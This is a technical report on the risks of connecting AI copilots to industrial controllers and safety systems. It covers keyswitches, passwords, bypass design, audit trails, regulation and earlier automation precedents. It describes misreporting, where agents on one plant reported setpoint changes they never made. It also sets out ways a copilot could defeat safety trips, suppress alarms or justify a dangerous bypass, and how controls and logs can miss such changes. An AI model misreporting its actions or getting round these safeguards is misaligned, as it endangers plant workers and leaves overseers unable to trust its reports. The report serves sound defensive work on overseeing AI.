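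Password protection is also software, although it can block more than a switch can. The Siemens (2014) manual for the S7-1500 describes a level called complete protection. Without the password, nobody can read or change the program or the hardware configuration, and even the operator's screen loses access. This would block setpoint commands from both a copilot and the operator. Entering the password restores full access for the user.

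A password therefore offers little protection if the copilot runs on a workstation where the engineer has already entered it. An intruder who steals the password can use it from anywhere, and the password function can be faulty. For example, a former password feature in the Tricon's engineering software could let an attacker disrupt service, according to a vulnerability record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre. The maker removed the feature in 2013. Passwords are still worth having, especially on controllers without a physical switch, where they may be the only protection against a download.

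Removable memory can also require someone to go to the cabinet. The Tricon's installation guide has an appendix on replacing the chips that hold the firmware, the controller's built-in software, which a technician has to do by hand. But the controller runs from a copy in its memory, and Triton altered that copy. CISA notes that a full reset would erase the alteration, so the chips protected the original firmware but not the running controller. Memory cards vary more, and a card provides no protection if a download from the workstation also writes to it.

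### Why switches stay in remote

Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* describes the keyswitch as the most effective way to prevent unauthorised changes to a controller's code, but reports that plants routinely leave the key in Program or Remote.

Distance is one reason. If the controller is at a pumping station an hour away, an engineer who wants to correct one line of code has to drive there or ask someone on site to turn the key. Frequent changes add up even within a factory. Suppose an engineer makes 12 edits a week on different machines and each walk to a cabinet and back takes 10 minutes. Every edit needs two walks, one to unlock the controller and one to lock it again:

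12 × 2 × 10 = 240 minutes

That is four hours a week. An engineering copilot could make this worse, because faster drafting probably means more edits to download.

Continuous production is another reason. A plant that can't stop has to edit its programs while they run, and a Logix controller allows this in REM but not in RUN. Moving the switch from RUN to REM keeps the process going, but turning it too far, to PROG, stops the control program, so some engineers may prefer not to touch it.

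Plants may also leave the key at PROGRAM because they misunderstand what each position does. A blog post by titaniumaics (2018) reports that Tricon keys were often at PROGRAM so that the main control system could write values to the safety controller. According to Invensys' manual, REMOTE allows the same writes but blocks downloads. If the blog is right, those plants left their safety programs open to change for no benefit.

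Turning the switch only when needed greatly shortens the exposure. If each of the 12 edits takes half an hour, the controllers are unlocked for 6 hours a week in total, usually one at a time. With the switches always at REM, each controller is unlocked for all 168 hours. The reduction in risk is smaller than the reduction in hours, however, because an engineer is most likely to be using the copilot during those 6 hours. An unlocked controller accepts the copilot's downloads as well as the engineer's, so the engineer should check what the controller is running before locking it again.

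The EU's Machinery Regulation may change these habits. The security company Forescout says that from 2027 the regulation will require safety controllers to be protected against corruption, and it expects the requirement to draw attention back to the mode switch.

### What an alarm adds

An alarm on the switch position alerts operators when a controller would accept changes, though it doesn't block them. ICS-CERT and the FBI recommend one for safety controllers whose switch is set to PROGRAM. Instrumentation Tools' *Track PLC Operating Modes*, which reproduces an industry list of secure programming practices, recommends an alarm whenever a PLC is not in RUN. Operators who know someone is working on the controller can acknowledge the alarm and carry on. The list also recommends repeating the alarm towards the end of the shift, when the person who turned the key may be about to go home.

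The two rules can give different results. On a Tricon, an alarm only for PROGRAM misses REMOTE, in which a copilot could write values. An alarm for every position except RUN covers both, but it would never clear in a plant that always leaves its switches in REMOTE, and operators would learn to ignore it. This broader alarm is therefore useful only where RUN is the normal position.

A system separate from the controller, such as the operator's station, should read the key position and raise the alarm. A Logix controller at PROG doesn't run its program, so the program can't raise the alarm itself. At REM the program runs, but a copilot tidying the code could delete the alarm along with other lines that seem unnecessary. The Tricon makes a separate alarm fairly easy to set up because outside devices can read its key position.

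Security companies disagree about whether a plant can monitor the switch from the network alone. Forescout says it can't, because the switch position produces no network traffic. Dragos' *Detecting PLC Switch Position Changes Through the Network* says position changes are detectable. Both may be right about different methods, since a passive monitoring tool can't detect the position until some device requests or transmits it. Forescout adds that some monitoring tools can detect the download command, which would reveal a download even if the position alarm failed.

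An operator may not read the alarm until a download has finished, so a plant could use the same signal to disconnect the copilot from the controller whenever the switch leaves RUN, unless an engineer has approved the copilot for that job. If the key is left in the switch, anyone who can open the cabinet can unlock the controller. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises owners to remove the key and secure it, and the FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and formal procedures for changing key positions.

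## Keeping safety systems and bypasses out of reach

In 2017, intruders attacked Tricon controllers in a safety instrumented system (SIS), the separate equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when its normal controls fail. A copilot that could write to such a system might disable it without anyone noticing until the plant needed it. Even without access to the SIS, a copilot can increase the danger by making emergencies more frequent.

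### What the system does and how often it fails

Suppose the liquid in the heated tank decomposes violently above 100 °C. The tank's SIS has its own temperature sensor, a safety controller and a second valve on the steam line. At 95 °C the safety controller closes that valve, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers call this a trip, and they call an event that requires one a demand. The current edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, counts every device from the sensor to the valve as part of the SIS (IEC, 2016).

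An SIS can go years without a demand, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests it. If such faults occur λ times a year and engineers test every T years, each fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The function is then out of order for a fraction of the time equal to about

λ × T / 2

This is also its average probability of failure on demand. With 0.02 faults a year and a yearly test, it is 0.01.

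IEC 61511 uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 edition.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
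| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank's trip has a calculated probability of failure on demand of exactly 0.01, which puts it at the most reliable end of SIL 1, on the border with SIL 2. The calculation covers random hardware faults. According to the standard, engineers can assess many other causes of failure only qualitatively. If a copilot changed the trip limit from 95 to 195 °C, the trip would fail on every demand, but the calculated probability would still be 0.01.

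### Why the standard requires independence

If the ordinary controller also performed the trip, one fault could both overheat the tank and disable the protection against overheating. The 61508 Association, an industry group for functional safety, gives this as the first of five reasons for separation in its guide *Integrated and Separate* (2017). The others include access security and being able to change the ordinary controls without disturbing the SIS. The group notes that engineers change ordinary controls far more often than safety systems, and an engineering copilot will probably increase that difference.

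The 2003 text's definition of adequate independence fits copilots well. It requires that neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor "programming access" to their software can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. Even if a copilot rewrote the tank's ordinary program as badly as possible, the trip at 95 °C would still have to work. Where one system performs both kinds of function, any software that can harm a safety function counts as part of the SIS and must meet the requirements for the highest SIL in the SIS, which would be very hard to show for a language model.

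### Program changes, bypasses and access

Before anyone changes a safety instrumented system (SIS), IEC 61511 requires authorisation and an analysis of how the change affects safety. Engineers must also test that the unchanged parts still work. The 2016 edition added a full validation to the proof test that follows a program change (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*). A copilot could draft safety code in seconds, but this would save little time because most of the work comes after drafting. Giving even a very accurate model write access to safety code would therefore bring the plant little benefit.

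A bypass deliberately and temporarily disables a safety function, for example so that a technician can test the tank's safety sensor without shutting off the steam. Under the 2016 edition, the plant must set a maximum time for the bypass and provide compensating measures, such as a person who watches a second thermometer and can close the valve by hand. IEN Europe's *The World of Functional Safety Standards* adds that somebody must authorise, signal and document every bypass. A copilot can prepare the bypass form, but it should be authorised by a person who is answerable for the tank and preferably isn't under pressure to finish the batch.

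The time limit comes from the SIL calculation. The safety consultancy Kenexis says it must reflect the repair time or test interval that engineers assumed there. Derbyshire warns that the usual assumption of eight hours is often too optimistic. If a spare sensor takes two weeks to arrive and the trip stays bypassed, the function is unavailable for 336 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 3.8 per cent. Its average probability of failure for that year becomes

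0.962 × 0.01 + 0.038 × 1 ≈ 0.048

This is almost five times the design value, unless the compensating measures work.

The standard also requires key locks or passwords on bypasses, and an operator interface that cannot change the safety program. Under the 2003 text, engineers may have to disconnect programming panels during normal operation, which would also keep out a copilot on the engineering workstation.

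### What the exclusion has to cover

Blocking edits to the safety program is not enough, because a copilot could defeat the tank's trip in several other ways.

| What to protect | How a copilot could defeat it | What can prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Safety logic | Delete or alter the rule that closes the valve | No login for the safety controller; keyswitch at RUN |
| Trip limits | Raise 95 °C, or rescale the safety sensor so that it reads low | Write protection on the sensor as well as the controller |
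| Bypasses and overrides | Set a bypass, or force the sensor's input to 70 °C | A key-operated switch outside the software |
| Alarms | Suppress the alarm that reports a bypass or a faulty sensor | No permission to change or silence these alarms |
| Shared engineering workstation | Use an engineer's open session to reach the safety project | A separate workstation, or at least a separate login |
| Combined controller | Change ordinary data that the safety program reads | A fixed, reviewed interface between the two programs |

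Some trip limits depend on the selected recipe, a setting that looks harmless. The 2003 text allows the SIS of a batch process to use different setpoints or logic for different recipes, with the selection made from the operator's screen. On such a plant, anyone with permission to select a recipe may also be able to change the safety setpoints or logic.

When the SIS detects a fault in itself and safety then depends on an operator closing a valve, the standard treats the alarm that alerts the operator as part of the SIS. A copilot that suppresses nuisance alarms could therefore weaken a safety function by silencing this one.

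Bypasses are the most likely gap. Schneider Electric lists the operator screens of the ordinary control system among the traditional places from which people start one. If a copilot can write whatever the operator's screen can write, it may have bypass authority that nobody intended to give it. Kenexis describes four designs:

- A separate key-operated switch for each sensor is beyond the reach of any software, but it is expensive and takes up space.
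- A common compromise is a bypass button on the screen that works only while a hardwired "bypass enable" switch is on. It protects the tank from a copilot unless somebody leaves the switch on.
- In a third design the SIS asks the control system to confirm the request before accepting it. This catches garbled messages, but a copilot inside the control system might supply the confirmation itself.
- A separate operator interface for the SIS still needs one of the last two checks, because the interface itself can fail.

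The 61508 Association described integrated systems, in which ordinary and safety controllers share a network and sometimes a workstation, as increasingly common. Single controllers that run both the ordinary and safety programs were still rare in 2017, and the group considers it harder to demonstrate that the two programs are independent in such controllers.

Siemens' S7-1200 and S7-1500 ranges include controllers of this combined type. Siemens' *Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500* (2018) separates the standard program from the safety program. A password protects the safety program, but according to Siemens' *Configuring Fail-Safe Controllers* it does not cover standard data blocks that the safety program reads or writes. A copilot without the password could therefore edit such a block. The engineer would then have to recompile the safety program and could notice the change. Siemens calls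 for a defined interface between the two programs that the standard programmer never has to change.

### Vendors' rules for safety code

Rockwell Automation's Design Studio copilot can explain safety-related code and device configuration but not modify them, according to the manual. Including configuration is sensible because a wrongly configured safety input can be as dangerous as wrong logic. Explaining safety code is also the most useful thing a copilot can do here, because engineers rarely open that code and may have forgotten why it was written.

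The manual doesn't describe what enforces the rule or how the copilot identifies safety-related code. The tank's interlock at 90 °C is part of the ordinary program, so a filter that looks for safety programs would probably let the copilot edit it. The plant's risk assessment may still rely on that interlock. IEC 61511 lets an owner claim up to a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system, and the owner loses that reduction if an edit breaks the interlock.

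Siemens' product page for its Eigen Engineering Agent does not mention safety programs. A buyer should check the manual to see whether the agent can open or change safety code, and whether a permission or only a prompt limits its access. The buyer should also ask Emerson, Honeywell and Schneider these questions about their copilots.

A vendor's rule also applies only to that vendor's copilot. A general-purpose model can still create program blocks through a connector such as *TiaCommander*, so the protection has to be built into the engineering software and the controller. *Safety PLC Password Protection* describes a suitable arrangement in Phoenix Contact's software, where one password protects the safety parts of the project and another controls writing to the safety controller. Users who are logged off can still read the controller's safety data, so a copilot without either password could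 explain the running system but not alter it. This protection weakens once an engineer logs in on the same workstation.

Standards also restrict AI within the safety system itself. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 excluded artificial intelligence from general-purpose controllers that owners chose for SIL 2 functions based on past use. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, is more permissive. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft would by itself cover one class of AI-related software, and would cover a second class only with additional requirements from another document. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition in early 2027. Being able to certify some AI components would not alone justify giving a copilot access to an SIS.

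### More demands on an untouched safety system

Even a perfect exclusion leaves a route to harm. The rate of dangerous events that get past the SIS, called the hazard rate, is the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. For the tank:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

That is one event in 1,000 years. A rate of 0.1 demands a year is realistic because, under the 2003 text, owners cannot assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year.

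Now suppose a copilot keeps the setpoint at 75 °C, the top of its permitted band, because the liquid pumps faster when hot. Disturbances that used to end at 88 °C now sometimes reach 95 °C, and demands rise to 0.5 a year:

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

The hazard rate is five times higher, or one event in 200 years, though nobody touched the safety system and every write passed the guard. An advisory-only copilot would have the same effect if operators entered its setpoints. To bring the hazard rate back to 0.001 per year, the plant would need a trip with a failure probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. It could buy better equipment or test the trip more often, which by the formula for hidden faults means about every ten weeks instead of once a year.

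The increase is hard to detect from trips alone. If demands occur at random at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of none in the first year is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, so a year without trips is weak evidence against an increase. Counting how often the tank exceeds 85 °C would give an earlier warning.

The 2003 text advises plants to review changes to ordinary controls and operating conditions for their effect on demands. Giving a copilot permission to write setpoints should therefore prompt a review, even if the copilot can't reach the SIS. The 2016 edition also requires plants to collect data on demands and check whether the assumptions in their risk assessments still hold. The copilot might improve safety, since keeping the tank steadier could halve the demands and therefore the hazard rate.

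The two effects multiply. With 0.5 demands and two weeks of bypass per year, the hazard rate is 0.5 × 0.048 = 0.024 per year, or about one event every 42 years.

### Letting a copilot see trips and bypasses

An operator may see a bypassed high-temperature trip on one screen and a request for a hotter batch on another, hours apart and on different shifts. A copilot with read access to both could point out that the tank is about to run at 75 °C with the trip disabled. Ordinary software is more reliable for tracking whether a bypass has exceeded its time limit. A language model is more useful for combinations that nobody has programmed software to detect, such as a bypass, a maintenance note about a sticking steam valve and a change of recipe.

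The same access makes the copilot more persuasive. Suppose the safety sensor reads 94 °C and the ordinary one reads 71 °C, and an operator who wants to save the batch asks whether it's safe to bypass the trip. The copilot finds records showing that the safety sensor drifted last year and that two similar bypasses ended without incident. It uses them to write a more convincing justification than it could have written without them. If the ordinary sensor is the faulty one this time, an operator who accepts that justification disables the protection while the tank is overheating.

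If the copilot reads from a copy of the data that doesn't include the latest bypass, it may report that all trips are active, and an operator who trusts it may not check the bypass panel. An intruder could also use a list of active bypasses to learn when the plant is easiest to damage, which is a reason to keep the list out of a cloud service.

CISA and its partners warn against using language models for safety decisions. This is relevant to the bypass request, but it doesn't rule out letting a copilot raise concerns that leave the protection in place. A reasonable compromise is to let the copilot read trip status and bypasses through a read-only connection and raise objections, but never recommend or justify a bypass. A mistaken objection delays the operator by a few minutes, which is less serious than losing the trip because of a mistaken justification. The copilot's silence must not count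 as approval, and too many needless objections would teach operators to ignore them.

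## Recording who changed what

If a batch in the heated tank spoils, the plant has to find out who raised the setpoint and why. Control software usually records a login with each change, but six operators may share one login, or the login may belong to a copilot that anyone on site can use. The plant needs to know who made a change partly to assign blame, and partly so that if a copilot made a mistake, it can check the copilot's other changes for the same mistake.

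### How the copilot drops out of the record

Shared accounts make changes hard to trace even without AI. If control room staff leave a station logged in as "operator" for the whole shift, the log shows which station a change came from but not who made it. A copilot that works through that station adds another possible source for each change.

A tool server usually has a service account, a login that belongs to a program. If ten engineers each ask the copilot for a change, the log lists all ten changes under "copilot-svc" and doesn't name the engineers. With ignition-mcp, the community tool server for Ignition, changes go to one of two logs, according to Socket's copy of the documentation. Changes made through Ignition's own programming interface appear in Ignition's audit log under the identity of the assistant's key. Changes made through the add-on bridge, which handles live tag values,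 go to a separate log, so someone who searches only the audit log could miss a setpoint change.

When an engineer pastes the copilot's draft into a project, the project history correctly names the engineer who added the code but doesn't show that a model wrote it. Similarly, when an operator types in a setpoint the copilot recommended, the record names the operator but doesn't show where the value came from.

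### One setpoint in five logs

Suppose an operator, Maria Ortiz, asks the copilot about a thick batch and approves its proposal to raise the tank's temperature from 70 to 73 °C. The tool server sends the change to the supervisory software, which runs the operators' screens and writes to the controller through OPC UA.

| Log | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Ortiz's question and the proposal of 73 °C | Whether the controller accepted it |
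| Tool server | A write of 73 by "copilot-svc" | Ortiz and her question |
| Supervisory software | A write of 73 by "copilot-svc" | The old value and the reason |
| Controller | A change from 70 to 73 by "scada" | Any sign of the copilot |
| Historian | A setpoint of 73 from 14:06:51 | Who or what changed it |

An investigator would probably start with the historian and work upwards. At the controller, a write can't be traced directly to the copilot, because the supervisory software uses its own "scada" account for every write. The investigator then has to match entries by value and time, which works only if the clocks agree. If a colleague lowers the setpoint 30 seconds after the copilot's write, but the tool server's clock is 40 seconds fast, the copilot's write will appear in the logs after the colleague's. The copilot will then seem to have overruled the colleague who corrected it.

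If Ortiz types in 73 herself, the link breaks earlier, because nothing connects the advice in the copilot's log to her entry in the other logs.

### A sufficient record

CISA and its partners tell owners to configure logging so that they can track AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. The logged AI identity should be "distinct from any typical machine or user identifiers", so neither "scada" nor Ortiz's login would do for a change the copilot made. Their example of an audit trail includes timestamps, inputs and outputs. An investigation of the tank would need more:

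| Field | Sample entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 2026-0417 | Finds the matching entries in other logs |
| Request | M. Ortiz, 14:02:10: "Batch is thick and pumping slowly. What can I change?" | Shows whether the copilot misread the request |
| AI identity | copilot-tanks; model 3.2, build 118; instructions version 14 | Finds other changes by the same version |
| Data read | 14:02:31: temperature 70.1 °C, level 62 per cent, pump current 18.4 A | Separates a bad reading from bad reasoning |
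| Proposed change | Tank 1 temperature setpoint, 70 → 73 °C | Shows whether the write matched the proposal |
| Checks | Range passed; step over 1 °C, approval needed; simulation passed | Shows which barriers worked |
| Approver | M. Ortiz, own login; shown 14:03:05, accepted 14:06:48 | Identifies who decided, and how quickly |
| Write | 14:06:50: 70.0 before, 73.0 after | Gives the value to restore |
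| Read-back | 14:06:51: setpoint 73.0 °C; 14:16:50: temperature 72.9 °C | Confirms that the change took effect |
| Time | UTC−5; all clocks within 0.1 s of the plant's time server | Puts the logs in the right order |

The record should include the model's output, because repeating the request later may produce a different answer, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. For a program edit, the record should hold the saved versions of the program from before and after the edit. Where Ortiz would otherwise enter the number by hand, an "accept" button that fills in the value and attaches the record number would keep the change linked to the record.

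### OPC UA audit events

OPC UA can link entries in separate logs. The client, such as the tool server, makes an entry in its own log and puts that entry's identifier in the request. The OPC UA server copies the identifier into its own log entry. According to the OPC Foundation's *4.14 Auditing*, a server that forwards the request to a second server includes the identifier of its own entry, so an investigator can follow the chain back from the controller to the copilot.

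Under the OPC Foundation's *6.5 Auditing*, a server that supports auditing must raise an audit event whenever a write changes the state of the system, such as when an operator changes a setpoint. Failed writes also produce events. The OPC Foundation's *6.4.3 AuditEventType* gives every event fields for the time, the server, the client's entry identifier, the user and whether the action succeeded. The application's identity is optional, and the user field is empty if the client connected anonymously. A write event adds the old and new values, but the OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType* lets a server leave the old value empty if it doesn't have it. A variant for device parameters, in the OPC Foundation's *8.5 FdtAuditWriteUpdateEventType*, can also record units, which would reveal a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

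None of these fields is for an AI model or its version. A plant can work around this by giving the copilot its own user name and using the record number as the entry identifier. According to the OPC UA handbook page *Standard Event Types*, an intermediate server may still replace the user name with one of its own accounts, but it must pass the identifier on.

The OPC Foundation's *4.4.1.3 Auditing* notes that not all servers and clients provide every auditing feature, so the support this chain depends on may be absent. The standard also calls for servers to report failed reads but not successful ones, so the controller's log won't show which temperature the copilot saw. The tool server has to record that value.

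### Audit logs in supervisory software

Ignition's audit table has columns for the action, its target, the value, the actor, the actor's computer and the time, according to Inductive Automation's *Using Audit Profiles*. The actor is the logged-in user or a description of the system that acted. For writes from another Ignition server, Inductive Automation's *Auditing Actions Reference* says the log records the actor but lists the computer as unknown.

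Users have found other gaps in Ignition's audit log. One reports in the forum thread *Include change from value in audit trail for tag writes* that the log records the new value but not the previous one. According to another thread, *Tag writes that weren't permitted to write due to user permissions*, refused writes still appear in the log, which could therefore show 73 °C for a tank that stayed at 70. A user points out in *Tag Event Script* that changes that begin outside Ignition don't appear at all. An edit from the engineering workstation would therefore be visible only in the controller's log or the historian.

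In the feature request *Add option to skip audit log in system.tag.write functions*, users ask to exempt scripted writes from the audit log because they overload its database. Their complaint is reasonable, but the tools in Ignition's official MCP module are also scripts, so a broad exemption could hide a copilot's writes. The retention period also needs checking, because Inductive Automation's *Audit Log and Profiles* gives a default of 90 days.

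### Comparing programs

Version control stores each saved version of a project with its author, time and comment, and shows the differences between versions. It records whoever saved the project as the author, so either the copilot needs its own identity in version control or the engineering software has to attach the record number to the edit.

However, the controller may be running something else. A comparison tool fetches the program from the controller on a schedule and compares it with the last approved version. It would reveal the change from "or" to "and" in the tank's interlock even if nobody had logged the edit. It can't identify who made the edit, and it misses any edit that someone reverses between comparisons. A daily comparison has a 3/24, or 12.5 per cent, chance of catching an unlogged edit that lasts three hours. Hourly comparisons would catch it but put more load on an old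 controller. A good compromise is to compare daily, after each download, and whenever someone returns the keyswitch to RUN.

### Protecting the log

An agent or intruder that can edit the log can remove its own changes. The OPC Foundation says that plants should secure audit logs against tampering but leaves the method outside its standard. A common method is to chain the entries together with digests, like those that can tie an approval to one exact change:

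digest of entry n = H(entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

The function H calculates the digest. If someone alters entry 5, its digest no longer matches, and neither do those of the later entries.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the digests. The plant should therefore regularly send the latest digest to a computer that neither the copilot nor its administrators can write to, perhaps through a one-way gateway. If it sends one every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries without detection. Chaining shows that an entry hasn't changed since the plant stored it, but the entry may have been false from the start.

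### Why the copilot's own account isn't enough

A copilot's account of what it did is generated text, and can be wrong in the same ways as its advice. On Joo and Kim's air-handling plant, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. The copilot's explanation of why it acted is no more reliable, because a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards.

The software that carries out each step should therefore record it, so the tool server logs reads, the approval gate logs decisions, and the controller logs writes. A log of ignition-mcp's `confirm=true` flag, for example, shows only that the assistant reported an approval. The record should still include the copilot's explanation, labeled as the copilot's, because it may show how the copilot misunderstood the request.

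### What the electric grid rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the power grid. NERC's *CIP-010-4* requires owners of high-impact and medium-impact systems to authorise and document changes to a baseline. The baseline lists operating systems or firmware, other software, network ports and security patches. It doesn't include setpoints, so a copilot at a power station could adjust them repeatedly without triggering this requirement, though a new control program might be covered as custom software.

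One accepted form of evidence is a change request with an electronic authorisation from a person or group entitled to approve it. The standard covers who authorised the change, regardless of who or what drafted it. For high-impact systems, owners must also check for unauthorised baseline changes at least every 35 days. If they check only every 35 days, a change reversed after a week has a one in five chance of being discovered.

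A successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, comes closer to recognising software as a source of change. It accepts "change records authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence, so a person could apparently authorise an agent once for a series of changes. The requirements don't mention AI. They cover changes that affect cybersecurity controls, including security log settings but again not ordinary setpoints. Owners must keep evidence for three calendar years, far longer than Ignition's default.

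The US energy regulator FERC approved the successor in March 2026. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), it becomes mandatory at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order's effective date. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives that effective date as 26 May 2026, which would make the standard mandatory on 1 July 2028, although the article gives 1 April 2028. Owners have been able to adopt the standard early since late November 2026, six months after the order took effect.

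### What the drug manufacturing rules require

The US rule on electronic records in drug manufacturing, 21 CFR Part 11, covers individual entries. Its *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure earlier information, so if the tank's setpoint is part of a batch record, the old value of 70 °C must remain visible after the change to 73 °C.

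The rule doesn't mention AI, and it is unclear whether a write a copilot makes on its own counts as an operator's action. Manufacturers would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity, because the rule also calls for checks, where appropriate, on the source of data or instructions. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* reports that in 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would not enforce Part 11's own audit-trail requirement for the time being, although the underlying manufacturing rules still applied.

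The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes stronger requirements for audit trails and a new draft annex on AI in drug manufacturing, with change control and human review where necessary. The draft of Annex 11, which covers computer systems, also calls for unique user accounts (ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*) and an automatic record of the time zone with each electronic signature (the blog post *Draft Annex 11, Section 13*). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents argued against an outright ban on language models in the AI annex.

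### Responsibility for an approved draft

The FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026) faulted a company for not adequately reviewing drug specifications, procedures and master production records that it had used AI agents to write. When inspectors pointed out that the company had skipped required process validation, it replied that the AI agent had never told it that it had to do this. The FDA did not accept this explanation. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output.

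DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its manufacturing duties. The factory also had insects and filth and released products without microbiological tests. But the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) draws the general lesson that companies remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including its omissions.

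Within the company, Part 11 requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures. Ortiz is therefore answerable for accepting 73 °C, and an engineer who pastes in a draft for the code as if they had written it. This is fair only if they could check what they approved. If the screen hid that the copilot's temperature reading was an hour old, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed or accepted that screen. Managers share the responsibility if they gave Ortiz 60 proposals a shift and no time to read them. The record should therefore include what the approver saw and for how long.

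Engineers may leave the copilot out of the record if naming it brings them extra questions. The engineering software should therefore label the copilot's drafts automatically when it inserts them. Code pasted from a browser chat window will still be unlabeled.

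## Pressure and precedents for giving software more authority

Software wrote setpoints in refineries and chemical plants for decades before anyone connected a language model to a controller. Plant owners have since let other kinds of AI run cooling systems and distillation columns. These cases are the best precedents for copilots with write access, although the software was much easier to test.

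### Advanced process control

Oil refiners have used advanced process control (APC) since the 1970s. APC software uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and it sends new setpoints in real time to the ordinary control loops (Yokogawa, 2022), which still move the valves.

Suppose the liquid in the heated tank should leave at a constant thickness, which depends on its temperature. Every minute, APC software would go through four steps:

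1. Read the thickness, temperature and steam flow, and correct the model if its last prediction was off.
2. Predict the thickness over the next hour for many possible series of temperature setpoints.
3. Choose the series with the lowest cost, J.
4. Write only the first setpoint of that series, then start again a minute later.

A typical cost formula is

J = Σ (y − r)² + w · Σ (Δs)²

where y is the predicted thickness at each minute, r is the desired thickness and Δs is each change in the setpoint. A larger weight w discourages big or frequent changes. Engineers add limits that the software may not cross, such as 65 to 75 °C for the setpoint.

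Much of the profit comes from running closer to a limit. If the tank must not exceed 75 °C and its temperature swings by 4 degrees either way, the highest usable setpoint is 71 °C. If APC cuts the swing to 1 degree, the plant can use 74 °C and pump the liquid faster.

An operator can usually take back control of a single loop by switching it to ignore APC's setpoints, or turn APC off. Each affected loop then keeps its last setpoint until the operator enters another. Control systems also commonly monitor a regular signal from the APC software and disconnect the software if the signal stops.

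According to Yokogawa, experienced operators have to halt automatic control and change settings themselves when, for example, rain suddenly cools the plant. Advanced process control (APC) also performs poorly when raw materials or machinery change significantly. Yokogawa was promoting an alternative when it listed these weaknesses, but they are inherent in APC, which relies on a model that such changes make inaccurate.

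APC is now common, and plants are still installing it. BFM Bourse's *Nippon Steel annonce des améliorations énergétiques et de qualité* reports that a Nippon Steel cement plant improved its energy use and quality after introducing ABB's version.

### Cooling in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software was by then controlling the cooling directly at several sites. The operators had suggested the change. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but following them took too much effort and supervision.

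Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It sends the best combination that satisfies its safety constraints back to the site. Doing this by hand would take an operator 4.8 hours a day, even at one minute per cycle.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before an action takes effect, the software discards low-confidence options, and the cloud software and the local control system check the rest against separate sets of limits. While the AI is in control, the system monitors for violations and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the site. After a violation, it switches automatically to a neutral state without sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

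At launch, the system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the site had used historically, and nine months later it used about 30 per cent less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, so the figures don't show how much Google gained by removing the manual step. They also cover only cooling, and servers use most of a data centre's electricity. Google kept the AI within narrower limits than it could have, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the limits later. The published results end in July 2018, so they don't show the effect of wider limits.

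### Reinforcement learning in chemical plants

For 35 days from 17 January 2022, the chemical company JSR let an AI set two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Changes in the weather disturb the column, and operators had adjusted both valves by hand because neither ordinary control loops nor advanced process control could manage them.

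Yokogawa had developed the AI, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. FKDPP trained on a simulator, not on the real column. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) reports that it needed only about 30 rounds of learning to control simulated processes stably. Unlike APC, FKDPP moved the valves itself, which gave it more authority than writing a setpoint within a band would.

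The 35 days came at the end of an 18-month project. JSR and Yokogawa first ran the AI on past data to check its stability and see what it would have done when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and checked whether the product would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the AI's values by hand at this stage. When the AI took over, the existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had a plan for AI malfunctions.

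During the run, operators repeatedly phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Human override is difficult in this situation because an unfamiliar move may be an improvement or a mistake, and waiting to find out is dangerous if it is a mistake. The staff now say they are comfortable with the AI and learn from it, though they said so in an interview that its vendor published.

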